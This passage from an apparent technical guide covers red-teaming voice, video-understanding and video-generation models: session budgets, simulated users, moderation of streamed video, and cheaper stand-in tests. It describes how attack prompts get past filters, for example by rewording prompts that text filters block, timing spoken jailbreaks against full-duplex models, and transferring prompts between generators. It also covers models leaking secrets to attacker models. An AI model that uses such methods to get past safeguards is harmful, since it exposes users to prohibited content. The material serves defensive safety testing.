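In most of the campaigns described so far, each attempt was one prompt followed by one finished output. Voice assistants, models that process a camera feed and video generators that respond to a user's controls take input and produce output continuously, so testers work in sessions. A session is a stretch of interaction with a series of timed inputs, such as a ten-minute phone call.

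Live sessions make testing harder because the tester has to supply speech or video, which takes more work than writing a prompt. The target's responses also depend on what happened earlier in the session, so a request that failed in the first minute may succeed in the eighth. Timing matters as well, because many current voice systems are full-duplex, meaning that they listen and speak at the same time. *μ-Bench* (2026) lists GPT-Realtime-2, Gemini 3.8 Live and Grok Voice 3.0 among them. *DuplexJail* (Roh, Chandran and colleagues, 2026) found that the success of spoken attacks on open full-duplex models depended on when the attacks reached the model, and that the effect varied by model.

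### Sessions and the clock

A thousand ten-minute sessions last 10,000 minutes in total. In one lane, where each session starts when the previous one ends, they take 167 hours, or about a week. A hundred lanes finish in 1.7 hours, but the tester then needs 100 times the capacity at once. To meet a deadline, the tester needs:

**lanes = sessions × minutes per session / minutes available**

Finishing the same campaign in an eight-hour night takes 21 lanes. As with video, rounds of revision have to run one after another, so ten rounds take at least 100 minutes with any number of lanes.

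By the rule of three, showing that fewer than 0.1% of sessions fail takes about 3,000 sessions without a failure, or 500 hours of conversation at ten minutes each. The tester can't reduce this by counting each exchange as a separate attempt, because exchanges within a session share a history and so are not independent.

Some voice services do not have to be tested in real time. Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) explain in *τ-Voice* that the developer interfaces from OpenAI, Google and xAI track time by position in the audio, so a tester can send audio faster or slower than it would normally play. Their software exchanges audio with the service in steps of 200 milliseconds and can pause the simulated conversation while a slow but capable language model writes the caller's next line. This makes the simulated caller better, but a session can then take longer than the conversation itself.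 Sending audio faster saves time only if the service also generates its replies faster than real time. Over a phone line or in a consumer app, the tester has to wait for the whole conversation to play out.

The machine cost of a session is roughly:

**session cost = minutes × (target + simulated user + speech synthesis, per minute) + judging**

The cost of running the target can grow faster than the length of the session. At 25 audio tokens per second, the rate Google's live service uses, ten minutes of sound is 15,000 tokens. If the target replies every 15 seconds and the provider charges for the whole conversation again at each reply, the 40 replies add up to 307,500 input tokens, about 20 times the number in the audio itself. A discount for repeated input would reduce the cost, so a tester should check the bill for a few full-length sessions before setting a budget.

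*DuplexWorld* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) reports 3,825 conversations between simulated users and five commercial voice systems. It gives a total of 387 hours of simulated speech, or about six minutes per conversation, but elsewhere gives a mean length of 14.9 minutes, which would bring the total to 950 hours. Run one at a time, the conversations would take 16 days by the first figure and 40 by the second, too wide a range for another team to budget from.

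### Turning text tests into speech

The quickest way to test a voice model is to convert existing text prompts to synthetic speech. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes this approach for one of the first widely used models to process and produce speech directly. OpenAI converted its text test sets to audio, played them to the model and usually scored only the words of the reply, so it could reuse its existing prompts and scoring tools.

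OpenAI listed several weaknesses of the method. Synthesisers handle equations and code badly, so a wrong answer may result from the synthesised prompt rather than the model. Synthetic prompts may also lack the intonation, background noise and overlapping speech of real conversations. A transcript of the reply records only the words. In rare cases during testing, GPT-4o began to imitate the user's voice, which a judge reading the transcript could not have noticed. OpenAI built a separate classifier to compare the model's voice with the approved ones.

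Human testers covered some of what the converted prompts left out. More than 100 outside red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, tested GPT-4o in four phases from March to June 2024. In the first phase, ten people tested single exchanges. In the last, 65 people held real-time conversations through the iPhone app, with the same interface and delays that customers would have.

OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) compares the full-duplex model GPT-Live-1 with Advanced Voice Mode, which it replaced for paying users in July 2026. OpenAI tested both models on audio from users who had agreed to share it and on synthetic speech written to target difficult cases. In the table, higher scores mean safer responses.

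| Category | Real users' audio, old model | Real users' audio, GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic speech, old model | Synthetic speech, GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |

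The results of the two tests differ most on emotional reliance, where a user comes to depend on the assistant for emotional support. The test with synthetic speech shows a large improvement, so a team that ran only that test would have reported clear progress. The test with real audio shows a small decline that is not statistically significant.

The conversations differed in content as well as voice, so the voices may not explain the difference. OpenAI notes that real users' conversations often had longer histories, more ambiguous requests and persistent attempts to steer the model. It is also unclear from the card whether the model heard the original recordings or received transcripts, which would not test tone or noise. Both sets concentrated on cases that the older models handled badly. This favours GPT-Live-1 in the comparison, because prompts chosen for one model's weaknesses may not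 be hard for another.

Red teamers attacked GPT-Live in three rounds, the first before it had any safety training. They tested the model without the product's other safeguards, so their results cover only part of what a customer uses. The released system checks speech during the call and can steer or interrupt a reply, play a spoken warning, show support resources as text or end the call. A session therefore needs a more detailed score than "safe" or "unsafe", including how much the model said before a safeguard acted.

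Some safeguards also carry over from one session to the next. OpenAI can degrade the service for users who repeatedly abuse it, as a safeguard against biological and chemical risks. If a campaign sends thousands of attacks from one account, its later sessions may test a more restricted product than ordinary customers use. Outside testers should arrange access with the provider or record any restrictions on the account.

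### Accents, noise and interruptions

In *τ-Voice*, Ray and colleagues gave voice models 278 customer-service tasks and checked whether each conversation left the company's records in the correct state. The text model GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks, while voice models completed 31–51% with clean audio and 26–38% under realistic conditions. For the 114 retail tasks, the study also added each source of difficulty separately.

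| Condition | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean audio, American accents | 45% | 71% | 48% |
| Background noise and poor line | 40% | 67% | 46% |
| Varied accents | 44% | 60% | 30% |
| Interruptions and other turn-taking | 33% | 57% | 52% |
| All of these | 30% | 45% | 39% |

The tested models date from December 2025 to February 2026. OpenAI has since released GPT-Realtime-2, which *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) describes as OpenAI's first voice model with GPT-5-class reasoning. The scores are therefore out of date, but they show that the effect of a condition depends on the model. Accents lowered the score of xAI's model by 18 percentage points and that of Google's by only one. The effects are also not additive, since xAI's model scored higher with all the difficulties together than with accents alone.

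These figures measure competence, and safety may not change in the same way. In 2024, OpenAI found no overall difference between GPT-4o's refusals for 27 varied English voices and for its own system voices. A new model still needs its own test, but that doesn't have to be expensive. Running 1,000 sessions under every combination of noise, accent and interruption would take 8,000 sessions, or 1,333 hours at ten minutes each. Assigning each condition at random to half of the original 1,000 sessions would show its average effect without extra sessions, though interactions between conditions would be harder to detect.

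A safety test can also mislead when the target doesn't hear the attack, because silence looks like good behaviour. Bhosale and colleagues found that some of their synthetic voices were too quiet for a common default setting of the voice detector. One voice triggered no response in any of 27 sessions. In 67 of 128 simulations, the system greeted the caller and then fell silent. A more sensitive setting largely removed the problem.

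A model can respond to speech and still mishear it. In *DuplexWorld*, the systems got about one in six spoken credentials wrong. A red-teaming campaign should check what the target heard, using the target's own transcript where available, and repeat any session in which it did not hear the attack correctly. If 3,000 sessions produce no failures but the target did not hear the attack correctly in 600 of them, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 0.125%, because only 2,400 sessions count.

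Voice agents can also do harm through actions, such as changing an account for the wrong person. A judge who only listens to the call may miss this. In *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents*, Negi, Rawat and Jain (2026) reviewed 91 evaluations and found that only 13 checked the records or actions behind the conversation. They point out that stopping an agent's speech may not stop a task it has already started. The tester should compare the records from before and after each session, allowing time for unfinished tasks to complete before the second check.

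There is little evidence on whether an agent will obey a command from a bystander who has no right to give it. Negi and colleagues found 26 evaluations with several speakers, but only two checked the resulting records. *Duplex-MPE* (2026) contains 2,000 recorded-style scenarios with three or four speakers and an assistant, which must work out who is talking to whom without speaker labels.

### Models that take video as input

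When the target model watches video and answers in text or speech, the tester can reuse one expensive clip for many questions and many models. Testing a video generator means paying for new clips each time the developer changes the model.

At the rates behind the earlier Gemini figures, a video sampled at one frame per second uses 70 tokens per second for the picture and 25 for the sound. Ten minutes of video come to 57,000 tokens and cost about 23 cents as input to Gemini 4 Argon, compared with about a tenth of a cent for the 300-token text prompt in the earlier example. High-resolution frames raise the video's total to 183,000 tokens and 73 cents. If the tester asks ten questions in one conversation and the provider charges for the video each time, the video costs about $2.30 at default resolution.

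Making the video can cost much more than that. At Veo 3.1's price, ten minutes of new footage costs $120, so 1,000 different ten-minute inputs would cost $120,000. A tester could instead generate 100 eight-second clips for $160 and edit each into ten ordinary videos to get 1,000 inputs. These should not count as 1,000 independent attempts, because they would be less varied than 1,000 new videos.

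*Understanding and Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models on 30 tasks. The videos came from existing datasets, commercial generators such as Kling, and the researchers' own collection and labelling. For one task, the researchers inserted unsafe footage into safe videos so that it filled 10% to 20% of the running time, then tested whether the models recognised it.

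Frame sampling affects the target as well as the judge. Every model in that study received at most 64 frames per video, too few to be sure of catching an eight-second insert in a ten-minute video. Testers should find out which frames the target received, because a model that never received the harmful ones has not shown that it can handle them safely.

The 2025 benchmark also found no consistent advantage for larger models. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters ranked ninth overall, ahead of many larger ones. The models are now old, but the result is a reason to be careful about testing only a small version and assuming the large one will be safer.

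Testing with a live camera feed combines the costs of video with those of a voice session. The tester has to synchronise the video with the speech, and the target's reply may change what a real user would show next. Prepared footage is adequate for testing how the target reacts to a particular scene, but not for testing what happens when it asks the user to move closer or turn the camera around.

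### Live generators and interactive worlds

A live video generator shows each part of a video while still generating the next. An interactive world model generates a scene that the user can explore, and each action changes what comes next. The same prompt and seed can therefore lead to a harmless session for one user and a harmful one for another.

The number of possible sessions quickly becomes too large to search in full. If a user picks one of six actions every second, there are about 60 million (6¹⁰) possible sequences after ten seconds. A developer can reduce generation time by saving the model's state at a promising point and trying several continuations from there. One nine-minute opening with 20 one-minute continuations takes 29 minutes, while 20 separate ten-minute sessions take 200. An outside tester usually can't save the state, and repeating the same actions may not recreate the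 scene if one arrives a few frames late.

Live generation also needs a lot of hardware. The 14-billion-parameter live generator described earlier needs eight B200 GPUs per session. If it keeps up with real time, 1,000 ten-minute sessions take 1,333 GPU-hours, which would cost $2,900 to $10,600 at the H100 rates used before and probably more on B200s. Running 100 sessions at once takes 800 GPUs. The smaller version needs one GPU per session, so it would cost an eighth as much.

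Streaming also prevents a safety filter from checking the finished clip before anyone sees it, as it can with an ordinary generator. *Moderation in Real Time* (McDowell, 2026) describes how Runway, a video-generation company, plans to moderate live video. The system first checks the user's input. It then sends frames to a fast moderation model while the user watches, and stops the stream if the model finds prohibited content. Finally, it checks the whole video before the user can download or share it, because frames that look acceptable separately may break the rules in context.

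The frame check takes less than half a second on average. In Runway's tests, the input check blocked the most problematic content, but borderline inputs sometimes produced glimpses of prohibited content, such as nudity, before the stream stopped. This account comes from Runway, which designed and tested the system ahead of its next launches. McDowell gives no failure rates or figures for the slowest checks.

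For a tester, such a glimpse is neither a clean block nor the same failure as a harmful video that plays to the end. The score should therefore include how long the harm was visible. Suppose the service checks a frame every s seconds, each check takes r seconds, and a check has probability q of recognising the harm. If the harm stays on screen and errors are independent, then:

**average exposure = s/2 + (1/q − 1) × s + r**

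The first term is the wait for the next checked frame, the second is the delay from missed detections, and the third is the time the successful check takes. With four checks per second, a review time of half a second and perfect detection, the harm is visible for an average of 0.63 seconds. If each check has a 50% chance of detecting the harm, the average rises to 0.88 seconds. With the same detection rate but one check per second, it is two seconds. These averages assume that misses are independent, which is often untrue in practice. A moderation model that misses a scene once may keep missing it, and the harm can then remain visible until the session ends.

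Duration can change which of two systems looks safer. Suppose that in 1,000 sessions each, the first system shows harmful content in ten sessions for 0.4 seconds each, and the second in two sessions for 30 seconds each. The first fails five times as often, but the second shows harmful content for 60 seconds in total, compared with 4 seconds for the first. Both numbers matter, because a fraction of a second is long enough to show a disturbing image, and a user can record the screen. A report should give the share of sessions with any visible harm, along with the median, 95th-percentile and longest exposure.

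To measure how much harmful video users see, the tester has to record the user's screen with timestamps, because a stopped stream may leave no file to download and the moderation system's log contains only the harm it detected. The judge then has to examine the recording closely enough to find harmful content that appears for less than half a second. Harm that only the final check can detect needs its own category, because the user has already watched the video by the time that check runs.

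McDowell says Runway will use both automated and manual red teaming before each launch, with manual testers concentrating on borderline content likely to pass the input check. This is a sensible use of expensive sessions, because content that the input check always blocks does not test the live check, and testers can find it without generating any video.

### Simulated users and replayed sessions

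People can't hold a thousand conversations every time a developer changes a model, so testers either replay recorded speech or have software play the user. A replay gives every version of the model the same input, so testers can easily see whether an update has changed the response. But *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026) notes that fixed audio captures little of the natural flow of a multi-turn conversation. If the model asks an unexpected question, the recording continues without answering it. If each reply had a 10% chance of making the rest of the recording unsuitable, only about 35% of sessions would still make sense after ten replies.

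A simulated user can respond to the target. In *τ-Voice*, one language model writes the caller's words, a synthesiser speaks them, and further model calls determine every two seconds whether the caller interrupts or makes a listening sound such as "mm-hmm". Two people reviewed 91 failed conversations to find the first critical mistake in each. The simulated caller made that mistake in 21% of failures in one group of tasks and 10% in another. Ray and colleagues add that their caller is more patient than real users, has a perfect memory and reads the target's words as text instead of hearing them.

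The choice of model for the simulated user can affect results as much as the choice of target. Bhosale and colleagues kept the same target, GPT-Realtime-2.1, and changed only the model that wrote the caller's words. In tests of 45 conversations each, the target completed 27% of tasks with one model, 38% with another and 58% with a third. Testers who change the simulated user and the target at the same time cannot tell which one caused a difference in results.

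Telling a model to behave naturally doesn't guarantee that it will. *Prompts versus Rules* (Wang, Khasanova and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 conversations with the *τ-Voice* caller. Over the target's 346 turns, the caller interrupted 219 times and made only 13 listening sounds. When the researchers prompted three models to add hesitations, two of them put more than half of their "um"s and "uh"s on the first word of a turn.

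Wang, Khasanova and colleagues also built a simulator that interrupts and hesitates according to simple rules. It gives the tester more control and avoids the cost of about 64 language model calls per conversation. It isn't necessarily more lifelike. The study did not compare either simulator with recordings of people, and the rule-based one waits at least half a second before answering, whereas people typically wait 110 to 130 milliseconds.

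Even a convincing simulated user represents only one kind of partner. In *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) had three open voice models talk to one another. They ran 140 scenarios with all six pairings of the models, including each model with itself. They varied who spoke first and who played which role, and repeated each set-up three times, for a total of 7,560 one-minute conversations, or 126 hours. In one task, a model had to protect a secret while its partner tried to extract it. The same defender leaked the secret in 39% to 63% of conversations, depending on which model was attacking.

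A success rate measured with one attacker therefore depends as much on that attacker as on the target. A tester could run 300 sessions with each of three attacker models for about the same cost as 900 with one. The estimate for each attacker would be less precise, but the tester would learn whether the result depends on the choice of attacker. Kim and colleagues found that some behaviours depend much less on the partner. For example, how well a model kept to its assigned role depended mostly on the model itself, so one partner may be enough to test it.

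Replays are best for checking whether a known failure has returned after an update, and simulated users are best for searching for new failures. Testers still need a sample of sessions with people. At $30 an hour, a person's time for a ten-minute session costs $5, so 200 sessions cost $1,000, excluding the charges for using the target model. If these people pursue the same goals as the simulated users, the tester can compare the two success rates directly. Where people succeed more often, the tester can use their recordings to see what the simulator fails to do and add those sessions to the replay set.

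## Replacing full videos with cheaper tests

A tester can avoid much of the cost of video by first running a stand-in test, a cheaper test that helps predict the full video's result. The cheapest stand-in scores only the prompt's text, while others generate a still image or a rough clip. The tester then pays for a full video only when the stand-in's result suggests that the prompt may cause a failure. A good stand-in keeps most of the prompts that would cause failures in full videos and removes most of the others. The campaign will miss the failures that any wrongly removed prompts would have caused.

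### Scoring the prompt alone

Asking a language model whether a prompt is likely to produce a harmful video takes one short call. At the rates used earlier for judging text, scoring 10,000 prompts costs $34 with Sonnet 5.5 and less than $2 with Haiku 5.5. Generating the same number of eight-second clips with Veo 3.1 costs $16,000.

Text scores work well when the prompt names the harm. Cao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation*, ran 374 unsafe prompts and 225 benign ones on Self-Forcing, an open generator that shows a video while still producing it. A model that read only the prompts flagged 366 of the unsafe ones and none of the benign ones. An automatic judge found harm in 292 of the videos from unsafe prompts, none of which came from the eight prompts the model had failed to flag. A tester who rendered only the flagged prompts would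 have skipped 233 of the 599 videos and missed almost no harmful ones.

The results were much worse for 509 prompts that never name a harm.

| Kind of prompt | Prompts | Flagged from the text | Produced a harmful video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm implied by the situation | 150 | 37.3% | 30.7% |
| Harmless parts that are unsafe together | 132 | 8.3% | 16.7% |
| Scene that changes partway | 97 | 17.5% | 9.3% |
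| Ordinary footage in a risky setting | 130 | 20.8% | 23.8% |

In the second row, the text check flagged half as many prompts as produced harmful videos, so it could have caught at most half of the failures. The last row covers prompts that don't request harmful content, such as those for an amateur boxing match or a life-drawing class. The judge flagged almost a quarter of the resulting videos as harmful, compared with only 2.7% of the videos from ordinary benign prompts.

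This problem is common in red teaming because an attacker model facing a text filter learns to write prompts that the filter accepts. Cao, Ding and colleagues had a model reword the 366 blocked requests, and 154 of them then passed. Their average text-based harm score fell from 0.909 to 0.153, but 52 of them still produced harmful videos, which a tester who discarded low-scoring prompts would have missed.

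A search that relies on text scores therefore needs regular checks against real videos. In *Between Safe Boundaries*, Peng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) removed these checks from a text-based search against Veo 3.1. The average number of videos needed per goal rose from 2.46 to 5.28, and the share of goals reached fell from 69.6% to 60.4%. If the averages cover all goals, each success took 3.5 videos with the checks and 8.7 without them, or about $5.70 and $14.00 at $1.60 per clip.

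If a developer can run the product's own input filter separately, that is the one text test that loses no useful prompts. The developer can drop every prompt the filter blocks, because the finished product would never turn that prompt into a video.

### One still image

A video model can also generate a single frame. In *Early Failure Detection and Intervention in Video Diffusion Models*, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) report that a denoising step on Wan2.1-14B at 720p took 67.05 seconds for an 81-frame clip and 1.29 seconds for a single frame, a 52-fold difference. The single frame has a twenty-first as many tokens, but the time falls by more than that because attention compares tokens in pairs. If rental costs fall in proportion to time, a single frame costs 2 to 8 cents, compared with $1.10 to $4.10 for the clip.

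A still can show nudity, gore or a famous face, but not one action following another. Cao, Ding and colleagues compared an image moderator, which scored all 81 frames of a finished video separately, with a model that watched the video in short segments. When pornography began at once, the image moderator stopped 86% of the videos and the video model stopped 98%. When a harmful sequence of actions began partway through, the image moderator stopped 24% and the video model 61%. A single still would probably miss more, because it contains far less information than 81 frames.

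Stills are also weak predictors for models that animate a picture supplied by the user. *SafeGen-Bench* found, for example, that a starting image of hands next to a knife can lead to a cooking video or a self-harm video, depending on the prompt.

Stills can cause false alarms too. Kwon and colleagues describe cases in which a model draws everything the prompt asks for in one frame but fails to extend it into a coherent video. Each false alarm wastes only one clip. A larger problem is that someone testing a closed service may be unable to request a single frame and would have to use a separate image model, which has different training data and filters.

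### Short, small and few-step clips

Rough clips use lower resolution, fewer frames or fewer denoising steps to save compute while keeping some of the motion. Wang measured the effect of such choices in VidRouteBench, a collection of 64,109 clips from 16 combinations of open models and settings. The cost per clip varied 121-fold, from $0.0025 for a distilled model at low resolution to $0.298 for Wan2.2-A14B.

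Using fewer steps doesn't always save time. In Wang's measurements, Wan2.1-1.3B took 104 seconds with 12 steps and 91 seconds with 25, perhaps because other jobs were running on the same machines. Testers should time the settings before budgeting for them.

Fewer steps also reduce picture quality. Halving the steps of CogVideoX-5B lowered Wang's quality score by 0.90, more than the 0.60 gap between Wan2.2-A14B and the much smaller CogVideoX-2B when both ran their full number of steps.

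He et al. found that the measured success rate of their attacks rose with the number of denoising steps and levelled off at about 50. They suggest that clearer videos give the judge more visual information. A prompt can therefore look harmless in a ten-step preview and still produce a harmful video at 50 steps.

Rough clips may also trigger false alarms. In *Towards Understanding Unsafe Video Generation* (Pang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), 590 of the 937 generated videos that people rated unsafe fell into the category "distorted or weird". If the policy forbids disturbing imagery, a judge may flag a preview only because the model drew a body badly.

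Few-step drafts are especially poor at predicting how results will differ between seeds. Wang made few-step drafts with several seeds and checked whether the seed with the best draft also gave the best video at full steps. It did 28% to 36% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Wang tested for quality, and the result may differ for harm. Until someone shows that it does, testers should use few-step drafts to compare prompts, not to choose seeds.

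Short clips miss harm that starts late. When Cao, Ding and colleagues lengthened their videos from about 5 to 15 seconds, the share of unsafe prompts that produced harm rose from 78% to 85%. The two sets of prompts may not have been identical, but these figures suggest that a five-second test misses about 8% of the prompts that fail within 15 seconds.

Testers can measure how many failures rough clips miss on their own target. They take 100 prompts whose full clips have already failed and generate a rough clip and a second full clip from each, both with new seeds. The second full clip is needed because results can change with the seed alone. In the earlier seed test on LTX-Video, two full clips from the same prompt gave opposite results on 32% of goals. If 65 of the second full clips fail and 50 of the rough clips do, rough clips find 77% as many failures as full clips. Comparing the 50 with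 the original 100 would give a misleadingly low 50%.

### Distilled copies

A distilled copy is designed to run in only a few steps, so it avoids much of the quality loss that occurs when an ordinary model runs in so few. The three-step version of Wan2.1-14B described earlier can make 10,000 clips for about $256.

Distilled models can produce harmful videos when given unsafe prompts. Cao, Ding and colleagues tested Self-Forcing, a four-step distilled version of Wan2.1-1.3B, and found that an average of 46 of the 81 frames in each video were harmful. Two other distilled generators built on the same base model gave similar results on the same prompts, averaging 40 and 51 harmful frames.

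The study did not run the prompts on the original Wan2.1, so it does not show how many of the original's failures a copy preserves. Testers could measure this by running the same 200 prompts on both versions of Wan2.1-14B and counting, for each kind of harm, how many of the original's failures also appear in the copy. This would cost $220 to $820 for the original and about $5 for the copy. Without that count, a distilled copy is useful for finding prompts to rerun on the original, but a clean result on the copy is weak evidence that the original is safe.

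### Reading the unfinished video

Developers, and anyone who runs an open model, can start generating the full video and inspect it before it is finished. At a given step, they can get a rough estimate of the final video by removing all the noise the model predicts instead of only part of it.

In a 2025 paper at the security conference NDSS, Pang and colleagues trained a separate detector for each of the 50 steps of three open generators. The detectors for the early steps vote on whether the video will be unsafe. All of them must agree when three steps are used, and 60% must agree when 20 are used.

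A service would use this method to stop videos that look unsafe. A red-teaming campaign does the opposite, stopping videos that look harmless and finishing the suspicious ones. If r is the share of the steps completed before the decision, then:

**share of full cost = r + (1 − r) × share of videos flagged**

The last column of the table applies this formula to a campaign in which 1% of the videos would be unsafe. It leaves out the cost of the detectors.

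| Model | Steps read | Unsafe videos caught | Harmless videos flagged | Share of full cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagicTime | 3 | 91% | 10% | 16% |
| MagicTime | 20 | 99% | 2% | 42% |
| AnimateDiff | 3 | 89% | 7% | 13% |
| AnimateDiff | 20 | 95% | 12% | 48% |
| VideoCrafter | 3 | 80% | 13% | 19% |
| VideoCrafter | 20 | 94% | 13% | 48% |

Stopping MagicTime after three steps would cut the cost by 84% but miss 9% of the failures. VideoCrafter does worse because its estimate after the first step is still chaotic.

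These results probably overstate how well the method works. Pang and colleagues trained and tested the detectors on the same kinds of harm from the same generators, which are now old. When they used AnimateDiff to animate images instead of text, the share of unsafe videos caught with 20 steps fell from 95% to 87%. Under a stricter rule requiring all 20 detectors to agree, it fell from 74% to 21%. The detectors also need hundreds of labelled unsafe videos from the target before they can save any money, and they may miss kinds of harm that those examples don't include.

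Producing the previews can also be slow. Kwon and colleagues found that CogVideoX-5B's normal decoder took about four seconds per preview on an A100 GPU, roughly as long as a denoising step. They replaced it with a tiny network that makes a preview in about 20 milliseconds. A separate off-the-shelf model then scores how well the preview matches the prompt, which takes about the same time. Across 1,800 prompts, the scores largely settled within the first ten of 50 steps. Kwon and colleagues warn that such lightweight scoring misses subtle errors in motion.

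Wang's finding that low-step drafts barely predict the full result doesn't necessarily contradict this, because the two methods differ. The first ten steps of a 50-step run are part of the video the tester will finish, while a ten-step draft takes larger steps and can produce a different video. Wang also compared only seeds of the same prompt, and differences between seeds are harder to predict than differences between prompts. When both options are available, inspecting the full run also lets the tester keep the completed steps for the finished video.

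Researchers have looked for early signs of harm in several places. Kundu, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling The REINS*, found that safe and unsafe videos differ along a single direction in a video model's hidden states (the numbers that pass between its layers), even early in denoising. Pushing the hidden states in that direction made the videos safer, but doing the same to the raw noisy video did not, and it ruined the picture. For still images, *FlowGuard* (2026) converts the unfinished image into a rough picture and stops generation if a classifier flags it. *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (2026) instead compares the two passes that many models make at each step, one with the prompt and one without. That comparison would not be possible with a distilled model that makes only one pass per step.

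The generator's internal signals can also reduce the cost of judging. Cao, Ding and colleagues trained a small network to read the generator's hidden states and call the expensive video judge only for suspicious segments. On benign videos, the judge examined about a fifteenth as many frames. By their figures, this setup stopped 261 of the 266 videos with appearance-based harm that the judge stops when it sees every segment, but only 34 of the 40 in which the harm was a sequence of actions. On a distilled model, where judging every frame can cost more than generating the clip, this may be worthwhile for appearance-based harm.

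### Testing a cheaper model

If the target is a closed and expensive service, the tester can search for failures on a cheap open model and then run the successful prompts on the target. An eight-second clip costs $1.60 on Veo 3.1 and $0.64 on hosted Wan 2.2, but can cost a few cents or less on a small open model.

This relies on transfer, meaning that a test input found on one model also succeeds on another. He et al. measured transfer for all 20 ordered pairs of five video generators. The average success rate was 76.4%, ranging from 68.5% for prompts moved from Veo 3.1 to Ray 2 to 82.6% for prompts moved from Ray 2 to Hailuo 2.3. Prompts from the two open models, Wan 2.2 and Hunyuan-Video, succeeded on Veo 3.1 about 81% of the time. Transferred prompts did only slightly worse than prompts developed on the target itself. On Hunyuan-Video, prompts developed on that model reached 82.3% of goals,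 while prompts from the other four models averaged 76.9%.

These figures show what share of the stand-in model's failures also occur on the target, but the tester needs to know what share of the target's failures also occur on the stand-in. Suppose a search on Wan finds 100 failing prompts, and 76 of them also fail on the target, a transfer rate of 76%. The search has found 76% of the target's failures if the target has 24 others that Wan does not share, but only about 20% if it has 300 others.

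The same experiment gives some evidence on how many of Veo 3.1's failures a search on Wan 2.2 would find. Prompts that He and colleagues' attacker found on Veo worked 75.4% of the time on Wan, so a search on Wan could perhaps have found about three-quarters of them. But the same kind of attacker wrote all the prompts, and a different attacker might find failures that the models do not share. A search on Wan also doesn't test Veo's own filters, and it can't find a threat spoken in a Veo clip because Wan 2.2 produces no sound.

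Weaker models may also miss failures because they cannot generate what the prompt describes. He and colleagues suggest this may be why their success rate was lower on Ray 2, which follows prompts less closely. Kundu and colleagues tested nine open models on standard safety benchmarks. On one benchmark, 59% of Mochi 1's videos were unsafe, compared with 25% of those from LTX-Video, which generates a clip about 27 times faster. If both models received the same prompts, at least 58% of the prompts that produced unsafe videos on Mochi 1 did not do so on LTX-Video. On a second benchmark, the rates were almost equal, at 56% and 54%, so how well one model stands in for another depends on the prompts.

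Models also differ in how often they produce each category of content. Using the same set of prompts, Pang and colleagues found 39 political videos from MagicTime and 75 from AnimateDiff, but 445 pornographic videos from MagicTime and 391 from AnimateDiff. Both models are based on the same version of Stable Diffusion, so models with a shared origin can still fail differently.

A cheaper model allows more attempts for the same money. In VidRouteBench, Wang generated four clips per prompt with Wan2.1-1.3B and used a small judge to pick the best. This cost $0.296 per prompt and gave slightly better quality than a single $0.298 clip from Wan2.2-A14B. For most models, choosing the best of four clips helped about as much as knowing in advance which of the 16 combinations would suit each prompt best.

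The same reasoning applies to safety if the tester keeps the most harmful clip instead of the best-looking one. If a prompt fails on 10% of seeds, four clips from the cheaper model have a 34% chance of including at least one failure, so a single clip from the expensive model would need a 34% failure rate to match that. But a result about quality may not hold for harm, and a model that follows prompts better may produce more harmful videos as well as better ones. Wang's setting also differs because a user who wants a good video doesn't care which model made it, whereas a failure on the small model is evidence about the large one only if it recurs there. Buying more samples is clearly better when the cheaper model is itself the target, or is a product that users can also reach, such as Veo 3.1 Lite.

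A sensible campaign takes every prompt that succeeds on the cheap model and reruns it on the target, which costs $160 for 100 prompts on Veo 3.1. It also spends part of its budget searching the target directly, then runs the successful prompts from that search on the cheap model to see how many a cheap search could have found.

### Combining the tests in a funnel

Testers can use several stand-ins in sequence. Suppose a campaign scores 10,000 prompts as text, renders the best 1,000 as small clips and renders the best 100 of those in full. In the table, each small clip costs $0.24, the price of an eight-second clip from Veo 3.1 Lite, and each full clip costs $1.60, the price from Veo 3.1. Judging adds $0.015 per clip.

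| Stage | Tests | Cost per test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text score | 10,000 | $0.0034 | $34 |
| Small clip | 1,000 | $0.255 | $255 |
| Full clip | 100 | $1.615 | $162 |
| **Whole funnel** | | | **$451** |

Rendering and judging all 10,000 prompts in full would cost $16,150, about 36 times as much.

Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 prompts would produce failures when rendered as full videos. If the text score keeps 70% of those prompts and the small clips keep 70% of what remains, 49 are left. The funnel loses just over half of the failures, but each one it finds costs about $9, compared with $162 when the tester renders everything. This makes the funnel a good choice for a tester who wants examples of failures to fix.

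The calculation assumes that the two stages make unrelated mistakes, but their mistakes are usually related. Suppose that 60 of the 100 failures are visible in a single frame and named in the prompt, while the other 40 depend on the order of events and have innocent-looking prompts. Each stage keeps 90% of the first kind and 40% of the second, which is still 70% overall. After both stages, about 49 of the 60 obvious failures remain but only 6 of the 40 subtle ones. The total, 55, is higher than the calculation predicts, but subtle failures make up only about 12% of it, compared with 40% of the original 100. A developer who sets priorities from the campaign's report will therefore neglect them.

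The simplest remedy is to test goals that involve a sequence of actions directly with full clips. Letting more prompts through the text stage also helps. Passing 2,000 prompts instead of 1,000 adds $255, and if this reveals even two more failures, finding them costs less than it would by rendering every prompt. A surrogate model trained on earlier attempts might also choose prompts better than a text score does.

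If the funnel finds no failures, the tester has clean full clips for only 100 of the 10,000 prompts. The rule of three, adjusted for the share of failures that the funnel keeps, gives an upper bound on the failure rate. If the two stages together keep 49% of failures, the bound is 3/(10,000 × 0.49), or 0.06%. For the subtle failures in the example, the funnel keeps only 16%, and the bound rises to 0.19%. Both bounds depend on retention rates the tester measured on known failures, so they need to be checked against full videos from a random sample of the rejected prompts.

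## Choosing which videos to generate

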